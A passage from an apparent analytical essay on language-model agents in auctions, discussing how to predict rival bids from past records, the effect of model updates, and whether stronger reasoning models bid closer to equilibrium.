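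A bidding record helps narrow the possibilities, since the prompt matters only through the bids it produces. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* finds that models' choices shift predictably with context and are consistent with maximising some measure of value. If a rival's prompt stays the same, its bids may therefore be easy to predict even when its instructions are unknown. The profiler can best-respond to the bids it sees without a common prior.

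### Updates that change the bidder

A profile also assumes that the rival will keep bidding in the same way. This can hold well for language models between updates. Shah and colleagues repeated some sealed-bid auctions, showed the models earlier results, and found no meaningful learning. A model that does not learn may be slow to correct its mistakes, but its past bids still predict its next one well.

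A model update can suddenly make a rival's past bids a poor guide to its future ones. Suppose three bidders have values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the profiler knows that one rival values an item at 60. If that rival has been bidding 0.85 of its value, the profiler expects a bid of 51. But if the rival's operator has replaced the model with one that plays the equilibrium, it will bid 40. A profiler who relies on the old record would bid just over 51 to beat this rival, about 11 more than necessary.

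A model update may be hard to identify from a lower bid because a new prompt, a smaller budget or a lower value could also reduce the bid. If several unrelated rivals change their bids on the same day, a model update is a more likely explanation than separate decisions. The profiler should then give little weight to all of those rivals' old bids. But two rivals may run on different versions of a model, or their operators may update at different times. Neither *Engineering Simplicity* nor Shah and colleagues changed a model partway through a series of auctions, so the size of this problem is unknown.

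### Whether stronger models restore the assumption

The failures of rationality may well be temporary. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering were consistently more rational than those that do not, across model families and sizes. Without special instructions, the reasoning models chose the option with the highest average payoff. The auction results fit this pattern, since stronger models almost always bid their value in a normally worded second-price auction.

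GPT-5-mini's first-price bids suggest that beliefs can also improve. It bid almost exactly two-thirds of its value without seeing any earlier results. That is the best response only if the other two bidders do much the same, which they did because they were copies of the same model. GPT-5-mini may have reasoned about its rivals or recalled the textbook formula. Either way, if many models learn the same formula, a bidder's belief that its rivals will use it will be correct. Shared training could make bidders' beliefs more accurate, although it also makes their types less independent.

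This success came on a familiar problem with evenly spread private values. GPT-5-mini still made large errors in common-value auctions, averaging 30% of the equilibrium bid under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules. Those figures come from only 30 bids each, and newer models may do better. A more demanding test would use unevenly spread values, unfamiliar wording and a mixture of models, so bidders could not rely on a standard formula or on facing copies of themselves.

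Better reasoning may do less to solve the problem of hidden prompts. *Sparks of Rationality* also tried to give models emotions that change people's choices. The reasoning models reproduced these human-like shifts more faithfully than the others. A model can therefore be highly rational by default and still bid very differently when its operator gives it another character. If the operator wants to win an item for reasons unrelated to profit, a stronger model will pursue that goal more effectively, and a rival who assumes it is maximising profit will predict its bids badly.
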